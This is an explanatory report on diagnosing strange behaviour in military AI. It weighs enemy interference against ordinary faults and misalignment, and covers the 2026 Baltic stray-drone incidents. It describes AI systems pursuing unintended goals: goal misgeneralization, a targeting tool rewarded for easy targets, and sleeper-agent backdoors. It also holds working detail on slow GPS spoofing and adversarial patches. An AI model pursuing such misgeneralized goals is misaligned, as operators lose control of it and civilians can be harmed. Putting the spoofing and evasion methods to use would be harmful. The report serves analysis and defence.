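# Enemy interference and misalignment as rival explanations for strange behaviour in military AI

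## What is in dispute when a military AI system behaves strangely?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in drones that steer and recognise targets by themselves, in air-defence systems, and in software that helps staff read intelligence and plan operations. Sometimes one of these systems shows an anomaly, meaning behaviour that its operators did not expect and cannot yet explain. In civilian life, the usual explanations are a broken part, a software bug or an operator's mistake. In war, an opponent is also trying to make the system go wrong. Software that learned its behaviour from examples, rather than following rules a programmer wrote, may also work as built and still pursue a goal its makers did not intend. These causes can produce much the same behaviour but call for different remedies.

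In an invented case, a small unarmed reconnaissance drone is searching a rectangle of farmland for enemy vehicles. It navigates by satellite, with a camera and motion sensors as backups, and an onboard machine-learning model identifies vehicles in the camera images. Forty minutes into the flight, the drone leaves the rectangle, and a friendly radar detects it circling a point nine kilometres away. The radio link to the crew is intermittent. When it works, the crew get a picture of the ground and a status page that shows no fault. The detailed logs are stored on board, and nobody can read them until the drone lands.

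### Three explanations

The crew's first thought will probably be enemy interference. The term covers several quite different things:

- Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that a receiver loses it. The drone loses its link or its satellite navigation and switches to some fallback routine.
- Spoofing means sending a counterfeit signal that a receiver accepts as genuine. The drone computes that it is over the farmland when it is nine kilometres off.
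- A decoy is an object that someone has made to pass for a real target, such as an inflatable tank in a field outside the rectangle.
- An adversarial input is an object, image or signal designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. A pattern painted on a barn roof might register as a column of vehicles.
- Hostile intrusion means breaking into the drone's software or its ground station, for instance to change the route.

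Jamming and spoofing are forms of electronic warfare, the military use of radio and other electromagnetic signals to disrupt, deceive or detect an opponent's systems.

An ordinary fault is a hardware, software or human error that involves neither an enemy nor a wrongly learned goal. Suppose the crew programmed the drone to circle a set point if it lost its link, but someone entered the point's position wrong by five minutes of latitude. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so the point is a little over nine kilometres from where it should be. If a hill then blocks the link, the drone follows its instructions and flies to the wrong place.

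Misalignment is a system's pursuit of an objective other than the one its makers or operators intended. Suppose the developers trained the search software in simulation, rewarding it for each vehicle it found inside the search area, and every simulated vehicle was inside that area. Software that had learned to go wherever vehicles are would have scored the same as software that had learned to search the area. The real farmland has no vehicles to find, but there is a lorry park on the horizon, so the drone goes there and stays. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but departs from it in new conditions. It can happen without the drone having malice or anything like a wish.

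The status page can show no faults in all three versions. A spoofed receiver reports a good signal, and a mistyped coordinate is still a valid coordinate. A wrongly learned goal sets off no warning because the page reports only on components, and every component is working. The crew's map may not help much either, because it shows the drone's estimate of its position, which will be wrong if the drone is using a false position.

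### Which systems, and what their operators see

Drones are the most familiar case. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine there. A single strike by a small piloted drone takes three to six people, one of whom watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds. The crew therefore often has an instrument that shows jamming but none that shows misalignment, which makes people more likely to suspect the enemy before they have examined the case.

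A broken link also explains less about a drone's behaviour than it used to. Most drones that lose their operator fall or drift off course, as CSIS notes, but some are designed to carry on. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security. If such a drone turns unexpectedly after the link drops, the cause might be the jamming, a bug in the fallback software, or that software working as intended.

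Air-defence systems leave people much less time. Many of them fit the operator-supervised category in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite as Directive 3000.09. A weapon in this category selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The operator typically sees tracks on a screen, each with a label such as "friendly aircraft" or "missile". The directive requires the interface to give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Even with these, an operator may still not know why the software mislabelled a track.

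With language-model tools for analysis and planning (software of the kind behind chatbots), an anomaly is a strange answer. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a tool that gives an analyst a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians nearby. Suppose the list puts minor targets at the top. The analyst would see the same list whether an enemy had fed the tool false sensor data, an intelligence database was out of date, or, in an example from the memo, the people who tuned the model had accidentally rewarded it for choosing targets that are easy to confirm over targets that matter.

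People may come to see less of what such tools do. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes American targeting guidance from April 2026 that anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

### One list of causes

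The American military has an official definition of what it means for an autonomous weapon to go wrong, and it puts enemy action and ordinary error side by side. In the glossary of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform "as intended or designed". A list of possible causes follows in a single run. Sorted by the three explanations, it comes out like this:

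| Causes on the department's list | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, other enemy countermeasures | Enemy interference |
| Coding errors, malfunctions, human error, faulty interaction between people and machine | Ordinary fault |
| Degraded communications, unanticipated battlefield situations | Open: depends on what lay behind them |
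| None by name | Misalignment |

The bottom row needs some care because the department describes its list of causes as incomplete, so a wrongly learned goal can still count as a failure. One listed cause, "unanticipated situations", is also close to the conditions in which goal misgeneralization appears. Elsewhere in the directive, the department requires testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior" and asks for the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Misalignment therefore has a place in the policy, but the list would not lead a reader to think of it. Human Rights Watch (2023) observed that the department had carried the list over from the previous version of the directive, which dates from 2012.

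Putting enemy action and coding errors on a single list does help, because designers and testers then cannot leave enemy action for others to deal with. A weapon that a spoofer can mislead has failed, just as one with a coding error has. The words "actual or perceived" also mean that a crew can treat an anomaly as a failure without first proving that something is broken. And since the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement when the weapon fails for any reason, the operator does not have to wait for a diagnosis before stopping it.

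But the list gives no guidance on what to suspect first, which evidence would separate one cause from another, or what to do about other machines of the same type. What to do about those machines depends on the cause. If an enemy transmitter misled the drone, other drones of its type are probably safe outside that transmitter's range. If the crew mistyped a latitude, someone can correct the flight plan. If the software learned the wrong goal, every drone with the same software may have learned it too, wherever it is. The department wrote the definition to reduce unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or things that commanders did not intend to target, rather than to guide investigators, so these omissions are not really a defect.

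The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon, so it does not cover the reconnaissance drone in the invented case or a planning tool. Rosen and Anderson-Samways regard the exclusion of decision-support tools as a serious gap, since those tools shape decisions to use force, and they want the directive extended to cover human oversight of them. CSIS goes further and proposes to count software that selects and engages targets as an autonomous weapon in its own right.

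The definition may have changed since 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and the deadline fell in early September. A few news and web searches had found no text later than the 2023 wording by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, a report of 2 December on the Pentagon's plans for a new command for drones and robots, mentions no update either. This is only weak evidence that the 2023 wording is still in force.

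### Can anyone tell the difference?

In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kunertova (2026) argues that AI-enabled military systems become prone to "normal accidents" as they grow more complex, which makes foreign interference hard to distinguish from system failure. In the sociology of technology, a normal accident is one caused by many parts interacting in ways nobody foresaw, rather than by a single broken part. The reasoning is plausible. If a system regularly behaves strangely with no enemy involved, strange behaviour is poor evidence of an enemy, and an investigator who finds no broken part cannot conclude that somebody interfered.

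Her claim that interference and system failure are difficult to tell apart is a judgement. The study behind it drew on desk research, expert interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and a set of scenarios, but did not test whether operators or investigators can distinguish the two. Difficult does not mean impossible, and the degree of difficulty will depend on the system and what it records. System failure also includes both ordinary faults and misalignment, so a crew that ruled out enemy interference would still have to determine which of these had occurred.

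The explanations can also be true together. Suppose an enemy jams the drone's satellite navigation, so it switches to navigating by camera, and a coding error in the camera software sends it north. Or suppose the jamming pushes the drone over terrain unlike any in its training, where it starts to pursue the wrongly learned goal. In both cases, a crew that reports jamming is right but has missed a second cause, which can recur without jamming.

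Some cases fit the definitions of both enemy interference and misalignment. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If an enemy plants one in the drone's model so that a certain shape on the ground draws it away, the cause is hostile intrusion, but the drone is also pursuing an objective its makers did not intend. Rosen and Anderson-Samways classify such "sleeper agents" as adversarial compromise and reserve misalignment for systems that no adversary has touched. Sorting cases by who is to blame is reasonable for policy, but a crew watching the drone circle sees only what it does. The Center for a New American Security's comparison of compromised and misaligned models belongs with the discussion of failures inside the system.

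The cause usually can't be settled on the spot, so the dispute is about probabilities, and three terms help describe it. The base rate is how often a cause is responsible for a given kind of anomaly, before considering the details of a particular case. Along a front where jamming is constant, the base rate for interference is high. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. The clean status page is about equally probable under either explanation, so its ratio is close to one and it should not change anyone's opinion. Explaining away is the fall in the probability of one possible cause when another sufficient cause is known to be present. If the crew learn that a jammer was active nearby, they have less reason to suspect the software, but they still have some, and may have almost as much as before if jamming triggers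 the software's flaw.

The base rate for misalignment is the hardest to estimate. None of the works named above describes a fielded weapon that investigators have shown to be misaligned, but most are policy documents and none is a catalogue of accidents, so we can infer little from the absence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the technical failures they list have appeared in experiments with advanced models, but say only that these failures could plausibly affect military tools. The 2026 intrusions by AI agents, discussed later, involved civilian systems and no weapon. It is also possible that a misaligned drone has already flown and that its crew reasonably reported its behaviour as jamming.

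## How do jamming and spoofing make autonomous systems misbehave?

Jamming and spoofing usually leave a drone undamaged. They change what its receivers pick up, and its software then responds correctly to the wrong information. The drone's behaviour can look deliberate because it is still steering accurately, but towards the wrong place.

### Losing the position fix

A satellite navigation receiver finds its position by timing radio signals from satellites. Each satellite broadcasts the time and details of its orbit, and the signal's delay gives the distance to that satellite. The receiver needs at least four satellites because it must correct its own cheap clock as well as find its position in three dimensions. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error causes a large position error.

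The signal is extremely faint when it arrives. Zorri and Kessler (2024), in *Position, Navigation, and Timing Weaponization in the Maritime Domain*, give the power of a satellite in the American Global Positioning System (GPS) as about 50 watts and its altitude as 12,550 miles (roughly 20,200 kilometres). Spread evenly over a sphere of that radius, 50 watts is about a hundredth of a trillionth of a watt per square metre. The satellites aim their beams at the Earth, which makes the signal somewhat stronger, and receivers are programmed with its repeating pattern, so they can pick it out of some noise. But a jammer is thousands of times closer than a satellite, and a few watts on the same frequencies can be enough to drown out the signal.

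A receiver that loses the signal normally detects the loss, and the drone switches to a backup. The simplest is inertial navigation, in which the drone works out how far it has gone by adding up its measured accelerations and turns. The Belfer Center paper *Navigating Without GPS* notes that inertial errors grow with the square or even the cube of time if nothing corrects them. If an accelerometer reads high by a hundredth of a metre per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the drone drifts off course in a smooth curve. The position error is half the accelerometer error times the square of the elapsed time, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten.

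Better backups compare camera images or the height of the ground with stored maps. Camera matching fails when cloud hides the ground, and terrain matching fails over flat land. The Belfer Center paper includes a simulated flight under complete cloud with 44 checkpoints. Terrain matching supplied the drone's position at 31 of them, magnetic readings at ten, and the camera at none. The drone relied on inertial navigation for the other three. This was one run of a browser demonstration without spoofing, so it is weak evidence of real accuracy. It does illustrate why two identical drones near the same jammer might behave differently if only one has cloud beneath it.

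The same paper argues that the more autonomous a machine is, the more it depends on navigation, since a machine that must find and engage a target alone has no pilot to notice that the landscape doesn't match its reported position. The symptoms the paper describes vary by machine. A loitering munition (a weapon that circles while it searches for a target) may strike something near the target, and a supply vehicle may stop. An operator could easily mistake the stray strike for bad target recognition and the stop for a refusal to move.

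Interference can also look like hardware failure. *Lost or Redirected?* (2026), an explainer on the Latvian news site bb.lv, says Russian systems such as the Krasukha-4 can burn out a drone's electronics with a narrow, powerful beam. If that is right, investigators who recovered the drone would find failed hardware and might reasonably call it an ordinary fault.

### How a false position becomes a detour

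A spoofer transmits counterfeit satellite signals that have false timing and are slightly stronger than the real ones, so the receiver calculates its position from them instead. According to Zorri and Kessler, a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed a drone in 2012, causing it to lose track of its altitude, and made a yacht in the Mediterranean change course in 2013. In June 2017, the tanker *Atria* was anchored off the Russian port of Novorossiysk when its receiver placed it at an airport 20 nautical miles away. Receivers on at least two dozen other ships also placed them at the airport.

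A crew at anchor will notice a jump of 20 nautical miles. Software may catch it too, because most drones do not use the satellite fix directly. A navigation filter, often a version of what engineers call a Kalman filter, predicts the drone's position from its motion sensors and then moves part of the way towards the satellite fix:

new estimate = prediction + K × (satellite fix − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the fix gets. Many filters also discard a fix that is too far from the prediction. In the case of the reconnaissance drone, suppose that K is 0.2, that a fix arrives every second, and that the filter discards any fix more than 50 metres from the prediction. If a counterfeit signal suddenly placed the drone nine kilometres to the south, the filter would discard it. Suppose instead that the false position slides south by five metres every second:

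| Time since spoofing began | Error in the satellite fix | Gap between fix and prediction | Error in the drone's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 5 m | 5 m | 1 m |
| 10 seconds | 50 m | 22 m | 32 m |
| 1 minute | 300 m | 25 m | 280 m |
| 30 minutes | 9,000 m | 25 m | 8,980 m |

The gap stops growing at 25 metres, so it never reaches the 50-metre limit. The filter corrects a fifth of the gap each second, which at 25 metres is five metres, the same distance the false fix moves in that time.

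The autopilot compares the estimated position with the planned one and steers to remove the difference, so as the estimate drifts south, the drone flies north. On an eastbound leg at 25 metres per second, it would track about 11 degrees to the left of the planned line. After half an hour, it is flying its normal search pattern, or circling, nine kilometres north of where it should be. The crew's map still shows it over the farmland, but radar shows that it left its area at a steady speed along a smooth line and stayed in a place nobody had sent it to.

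In this simplified version, the drone would not recover when the spoofing stopped, because the genuine fix would now be nine kilometres from the prediction and the filter would discard it. Real filters also track speed and sensor errors, and they can generally reset after repeated rejections, so the details vary a lot. But a drone can continue to misbehave after the interference has ended, and a crew that checks for a spoofer then will find nothing.

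Press accounts of the stray drones discussed below describe much the same process. Mediafax's *Letonia sugerează că tehnologiile rusești de bruiaj ar fi putut redirecționa dronele* reports experts' view that spoofing shifts a drone's path gradually without triggering corrections by the autopilot. More precisely, the autopilot's corrections bend the path, and because the shift is gradual, the filter does not reject the false position fix. Methods for detecting such spoofing belong with the other diagnostic checks.

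### Losing the command link

The radio link between crew and drone uses different signals from satellite navigation, so an enemy can jam the link without disrupting navigation. The two can still fail together, because many communications systems take their timing from satellites. When the link drops, the drone follows a rule that someone chose before take-off, such as circling, landing, returning to its launch point or continuing the mission.

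Any of these can look like disobedience to a crew that does not know the link has failed or has forgotten which rule is loaded. Suppose the link fails at minute 18 and the crew orders the drone home at minute 20. A drone with a continue-mission rule flies on towards its target, while one with a return-home rule turns back and appears to obey, although it never received the order. The next time the link fails, that drone might turn back during a mission the crew wants to continue.

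Return-home rules also depend on navigation. If the drone estimates its position nine kilometres too far south, it will fly to a point nine kilometres north of home and try to land there. Its behaviour then has two causes, jamming of the link and spoofing of the position.

*Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN on drones that keep operating without a link, reports an expert's warning that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might suffer a system error along the way and begin to act "contrary to its intended purpose", endangering friendly forces or civilians. The warning is an opinion and isn't based on a reported incident. It does identify a trade-off, because the autonomy that lets a drone fly through jamming also removes the crew's chance to stop it when something else goes wrong.

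### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states and Finland in 2026

In 2026 Ukraine sent hundreds of long-range drones against oil ports and refineries in north-west Russia, and some came down in NATO countries. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones*, by Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, describes one that crashed near a Lithuanian lake on 23 March without Lithuanian radar detecting it. On 25 March one crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. Two more came down in Finland on 29 March, and Finnish border guards found another on a frozen lake on 1 April, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

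The most serious incident came on 7 May, when two drones entered Latvia from Russia and hit an empty fuel depot at Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border. They damaged four tanks and hurt nobody (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). Latvia's defence minister resigned three days later, and the prime minister soon followed. On 19 May a Romanian fighter on a NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO*, calls it the first time an allied jet had downed a drone believed to be Ukrainian. The next day, an alert in Vilnius sent Lithuania's members of parliament to shelters.

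The incursions continued on 8 June, when a French jet shot down a drone over Latvia. ČT24's *Sestřelený dron přiletěl do Lotyšska z Běloruska, uvedl ministr obrany Melnis* reports that another drone, shot down there in mid-August, had come from Belarus. In October, Latvian police found the wreck of a foreign drone in a forest six days after residents had heard an explosion, according to Jauns.lv's *6 дней неизвестности*. Helsinki's airport closed for hours on 15 May because of a suspected drone, but the Finnish armed forces later concluded that nothing had entered their airspace.

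#### Who blames spoofing, and on what evidence

Ukraine, all three Baltic governments and much of the press attribute the stray drones to Russian electronic warfare. Russia denies causing such interference. Its defence ministry accused Ukraine of launching attacks from Latvian airspace (The Moscow Times, *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace*, 2026). Latvia rejected the accusation.

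Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, was cautious at first, saying that Ukraine would apologise if investigators confirmed that Russian interference had pushed Ukrainian drones off course, according to Dovhaniuk's *Latvian police confirm two drones crashed into oil depot in Rezekne*. By 10 May he was saying that an investigation had "proved" it and that Russia had diverted the drones deliberately, according to haqqin.az's *Киев подтвердил*. Höller called this the strongest public confirmation yet that Moscow uses the tactic. Sybiha's statement is strong evidence that the drones were Ukrainian, since Kyiv had little reason to admit that falsely, but he gave no data to support his conclusion that Russia diverted them.

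Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, told Reuters that Russia had increased the number of spoofing antennae in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36 in May 2026. In Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026), he puts their range at 450 kilometres without explaining how it was measured. The Lithuanian Ministry of Transport and Communications' *Europe must strengthen the resilience of its satellite navigation system* reports a similar rise, from at least five sources of interference in March 2025 to 31 by October. These figures all come from the same regulator, so they do not independently confirm one another.

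The growth in transmitters makes spoofing a more likely explanation in general, but it is less useful for explaining individual crashes. Auvere is more than 500 kilometres from the nearest part of Kaliningrad, beyond the range Kuliešius gave, although his agency's map showed false signals reaching across Estonia. South-eastern Finland is even further away. If spoofing misled those drones, transmitters near the Russian ports seem a more likely source than those in Kaliningrad, and the Lithuanian count does not include them.

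Both Reuters and Livingstone report that interference rises sharply when Ukrainian drones attack, which suggests that Russia uses it to defend its ports. But Ukrainian drones can only stray when they are flying, and those are the nights of heavy interference, so a drone with a failed sensor would also have crashed on such a night. The timing therefore does little to show whether interference made a particular drone stray (its likelihood ratio is close to one).

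Nor do the numbers of strays settle it. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic drone incidents and Russian narratives*, from a German political foundation, says that only a relatively small number of the hundreds launched have strayed, and still blames Russian defensive measures. One reason spoofing might affect so few is that Ukraine protects its drones unequally. An analyst quoted in The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* makes this point, and the newspaper adds that decoy drones can be easier to spoof. But ordinary failures would also produce a small number. If 500 drones set out and one in a hundred had a navigation fault, five would go astray with no enemy involved. (The one in a hundred is only an illustration.)

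Sources also disagree about intent. Sybiha described deliberate diversion, while the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung describes drones crossing borders unintentionally as a side effect of Russian defences. Pushing a drone away from a port requires much less control than steering it to a chosen spot in another country. The crash sites, which include a lake shore, a frozen lake and a forest, look to me more like a side effect than aimed attacks, but the depot and the power plant mean that deliberate diversion remains possible.

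#### What the inquiries found

On the day of the Auvere strike, the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces said that Russian electronic warfare had probably contributed to some drones losing their way. He also said that Russian air defence had been engaging them, according to Estonian World's *A drone from Russian airspace strikes the chimney*. Damage from gunfire could also send a drone off course. Estonian prosecutors closed their inquiry in October. ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident* reports that they had considered whether the drone was a stray Ukrainian one, consulted Ukrainian experts and commissioned forensic tests, but the explosion had left too little evidence to establish the drone's origin. Without knowing whose drone it was, they could hardly say whether spoofing, a malfunction or a badly planned route had brought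 it there.

Latvia finished a review of the Rēzekne incident in July and classified the report. According to Jauns.lv's *Ошибки нашли, виновных нет*, the review mainly examined communications and the authorities' response, and the public account does not explain why the drones strayed. There is also a separate criminal case, but the prosecutor general told nra.lv in December that charges over the drone incidents were unlikely and that the aim was to record events and secure evidence (*Apsūdzības diez vai būs...*). There may be nothing to examine from the drone shot down on 8 June, because the authorities called off the search for its wreckage.

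None of these published findings compares spoofing with malfunction or route error as an explanation. The closest is Britské listy's *Ze sestřelení ukrajinského dronu nad Estonskem nad letounem NATO je viněno ruské* (2026), which reports that Estonian ministers blamed Russian interference for the drone shot down on 19 May but had also asked Kyiv to choose its routes more carefully, as far as possible from NATO territory. On a route near a border, a smaller error is enough to take a drone across, whether spoofing or something else caused the error.

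Modris Kairišs, the Latvian officer who heads the armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, did suggest that the drones' own software had played a part. He noticed that both Rēzekne drones had hit the same point, and thought they may have carried AI programmed to look for certain targets and that the depot's tanks resembled targets in Russia, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026). On this theory, interference sent the drones over Latvia and their target recognition then led them to the depot. This would resemble the reconnaissance drone's detour to the lorry park.

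Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, contradicted this. When the American broadcaster PBS asked her whether the drones had chosen their own wrong targets, she replied that the two drones examined "were found not to be those type of drones" and that the details were classified (Schifrin and Kopelev, *NATO's Baltic flank in crossfire between Ukrainian drones and Russian targets*). She did not name the two, but she seems to have meant the Rēzekne pair. Her statement deserves more weight than his because it rests on an examination, while his is an inference from the impact point, but outsiders cannot check hers. Two drones with the same programmed target and the same false offset would also hit the same wrong place, though it would then be a coincidence that this place was an oil depot.

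### Weapons that turn back

A weapon turning towards the side that launched it is probably the symptom that looks most like revolt. Spoofing can cause this without any fault in the autopilot. Suppose an attack drone is flying west with its target 60 kilometres ahead, and counterfeit signals shift its computed position 70 kilometres further west. The drone calculates that it has overshot the target by 10 kilometres, so it turns round, flies 10 kilometres east and dives on whatever is there.

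Ukraine's air force has reported Russian one-way attack drones turning back towards Russia or Belarus, and Ukrainian officials have credited their own spoofing. Those reports come from the side claiming the success, and a radar track alone cannot show why a drone turned. The drone may have been programmed to turn to confuse air defences or to return under certain conditions, or its compass may have failed.

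It can be hard to tell from a drone's track why it changed course, as two incidents on the Baltic border show. *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that on 1 September one of about a dozen drones near the Estonian border headed for the city of Narva, then turned back towards Russia before crossing. Ukraine was attacking western Russia at the time, so the drone may well have been Ukrainian. If so, the turn may have put it back on course. On 1 November a drone that Latvia's military considered likely to be a Russian Geran, a type of one-way attack drone, entered Latvia and then crossed back into Russia. *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives no cause for either movement. Possible causes include Ukrainian spoofing and Russian interference meant for Ukrainian drones.

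### How often is interference the cause?

None of the accounts above gives the shares of failures in Ukraine caused by enemy electronic warfare, technical faults and friendly jamming, a breakdown that a commander weighing an anomaly would want. The Belfer Center paper cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments from 2024 that found that GPS disruption had damaged the performance of Excalibur, an American guided artillery shell, and of JDAM-ER guided bombs, but it gives no percentages. These weapons steer to stored coordinates and do not use learned target recognition, so the finding shows that interference alone can make a guided weapon miss.

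Even in a careful count of losses, the causes would be hard to establish. A lost drone usually takes its logs with it, and a crew whose video goes blank cannot easily tell whether the cause was a jammer, a hill or a failed antenna. If crews record such losses as jamming by default, the statistics will seem to confirm their assumption. The wreckage problem would be far worse at the front than at Auvere, where the inquiry had months, outside experts and peacetime conditions.

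Any figure would also go out of date quickly. Pilots over Lithuania reported satellite navigation interference 1,022 times in June 2025, compared with 46 times a year earlier, according to Euronews (2025). LRT's *GPS jamming incidents reported by pilots continue in Lithuania, regulator says* (2026) gave 302 reports from January to early March 2026, or roughly 140 a month, although the regulator was by then counting many more transmitters than in mid-2025. Perhaps pilots had stopped reporting interference because it was so familiar, or flew less in winter. These reports come from crewed aircraft and do not measure drone losses, but they show that the number of incidents does not depend directly on the number of transmitters.

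Friendly jamming also complicates the count. Zorri and Kessler mention, in a single sentence without figures, reports that Russian jamming in Ukraine was at times intense enough to interfere with Russia's own systems. Friendly and enemy jamming can look the same to a drone and to its crew's warning instrument, which may register noise without identifying who is transmitting. By the definitions used here, a loss to friendly jamming is an ordinary fault, a failure of coordination between units. Counting every jammed drone as an enemy success would therefore overstate the base rate of enemy interference, by an amount nobody has published.

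## How do decoys and adversarial inputs mislead target recognition?

Besides spoofing a drone's position, an enemy can leave the navigation alone and change what the camera picks up. The drone then flies where it should but reports, follows or attacks the wrong thing. For example, the reconnaissance drone might have the correct position but be circling the barn with the painted roof.

### How a picture becomes a score

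A camera image reaches the software as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. A recognition model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on labelled images. Early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as wheels. The last layer combines these patterns, called features, into a raw score for each class of object.

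A common final step, called softmax, turns the raw scores into shares that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the classes are vehicle, building and open ground, with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

The three shares must add up to one even when the object belongs to none of the classes, so a haystack under a tarpaulin might well get 0.84 for vehicle. The arithmetic therefore doesn't justify reading 0.84 as an 84 percent chance that the object is a vehicle. That reading would be justified if about 84 percent of the images with that score really showed vehicles. Developers can check this, but only on images like the ones they have collected, and an enemy will try to supply different ones.

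Detectors are models that find objects in a wider scene. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) describes an attack on a widely used detector, YOLOv3, which draws boxes on the image and gives each an "objectness" score for how strongly its contents register as an object. The software normally discards boxes that score below a threshold, so an enemy only has to lower a vehicle's score below that threshold to hide it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) shows simulated examples in which a patterned decal on a vehicle's roof reduced scores of between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, and the detector missed the vehicle. An operator who sees only the boxes would not know that the software had almost detected it.

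### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial inputs

A good decoy would fool a person as well as a model. If an inflatable tank looks like a tank from 500 metres, a model that labels it "tank" is working about as well as can be expected. Both armies in Ukraine have used inflatable and wooden copies of vehicles and launchers. A strike on a decoy does not show whether the recognition software or the person watching the video made the mistake.

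Camouflage, such as netting or cut branches, hides the features that give an object away. It can work on both people and software, though not always equally well.

An adversarial input exploits what a particular kind of model has learned, and it might not fool a person at all. In the best-known laboratory example, a special pattern on a 3D-printed turtle led an image model to label it a rifle. The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, points out that no ordinary deception would make a human intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle. A crew that sees such an absurd label may therefore suspect a malfunction before it suspects enemy interference.

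*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, also distinguishes attacks by the error they cause. Hiding a real target causes a false negative, while decoys cause false positives, which can overwhelm the staff who check detections until they start ignoring the software. In the report's scenario, people review only what the software has flagged, so a reviewer could catch a decoy but would never see a vehicle that the software had missed.

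#### Tyres on bombers

The most famous field example falls somewhere between camouflage and an adversarial input. A satellite image from 28 August 2023 shows a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with tyres on its wings and fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* says a senior US military technologist confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse weapons that compare a camera image with a stored one. The Defense Post (2024) described this only as the likely aim.

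The technologist was Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command. According to Business Insider, she described a "classic unclassified example" in which "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty identifying a plane pictured from above with tyres on its wings. She named no weapon and gave no test result in the quoted remarks. They support the claim that tyres can confuse this kind of software, but are weaker evidence of what Russia intended.

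Some observers thought the tyres were shields. The War Zone's earlier article *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* suggested that they might also break up the aircraft's heat signature and said that nobody knew how well they worked. The tyres are documented and their purpose is a reasonable inference, but these accounts cite no public evidence that a missile missed because of them.

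#### Marines under a cardboard box

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed a system to warn infantry squads of people approaching, and eight US Marines tried to get past it. Two hid under a cardboard box, and another carried fir branches and pretended to be a tree. The system detected none of the eight, according to Business Insider's account of Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre explains that the developers had trained it to detect people walking, not somersaulting or hiding in boxes.

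The story is second-hand. Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official, according to Hauptman's (2023) Task & Purpose article, *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*. The date of the exercise is unclear, and the system may have improved since. Still, the story suggests that an opponent may not need any mathematics to fool a recognition system. The Marines took a day to work out what the system relied on, and a human sentry would have seen through most of their tricks.

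### How an attacker computes an adversarial input

An attacker who does use mathematics usually starts from this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over every δ for which ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and f is the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, and ε limits the size of that change. The attacker picks whichever change within that limit makes the model most wrong. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker instead minimises the loss for that answer.

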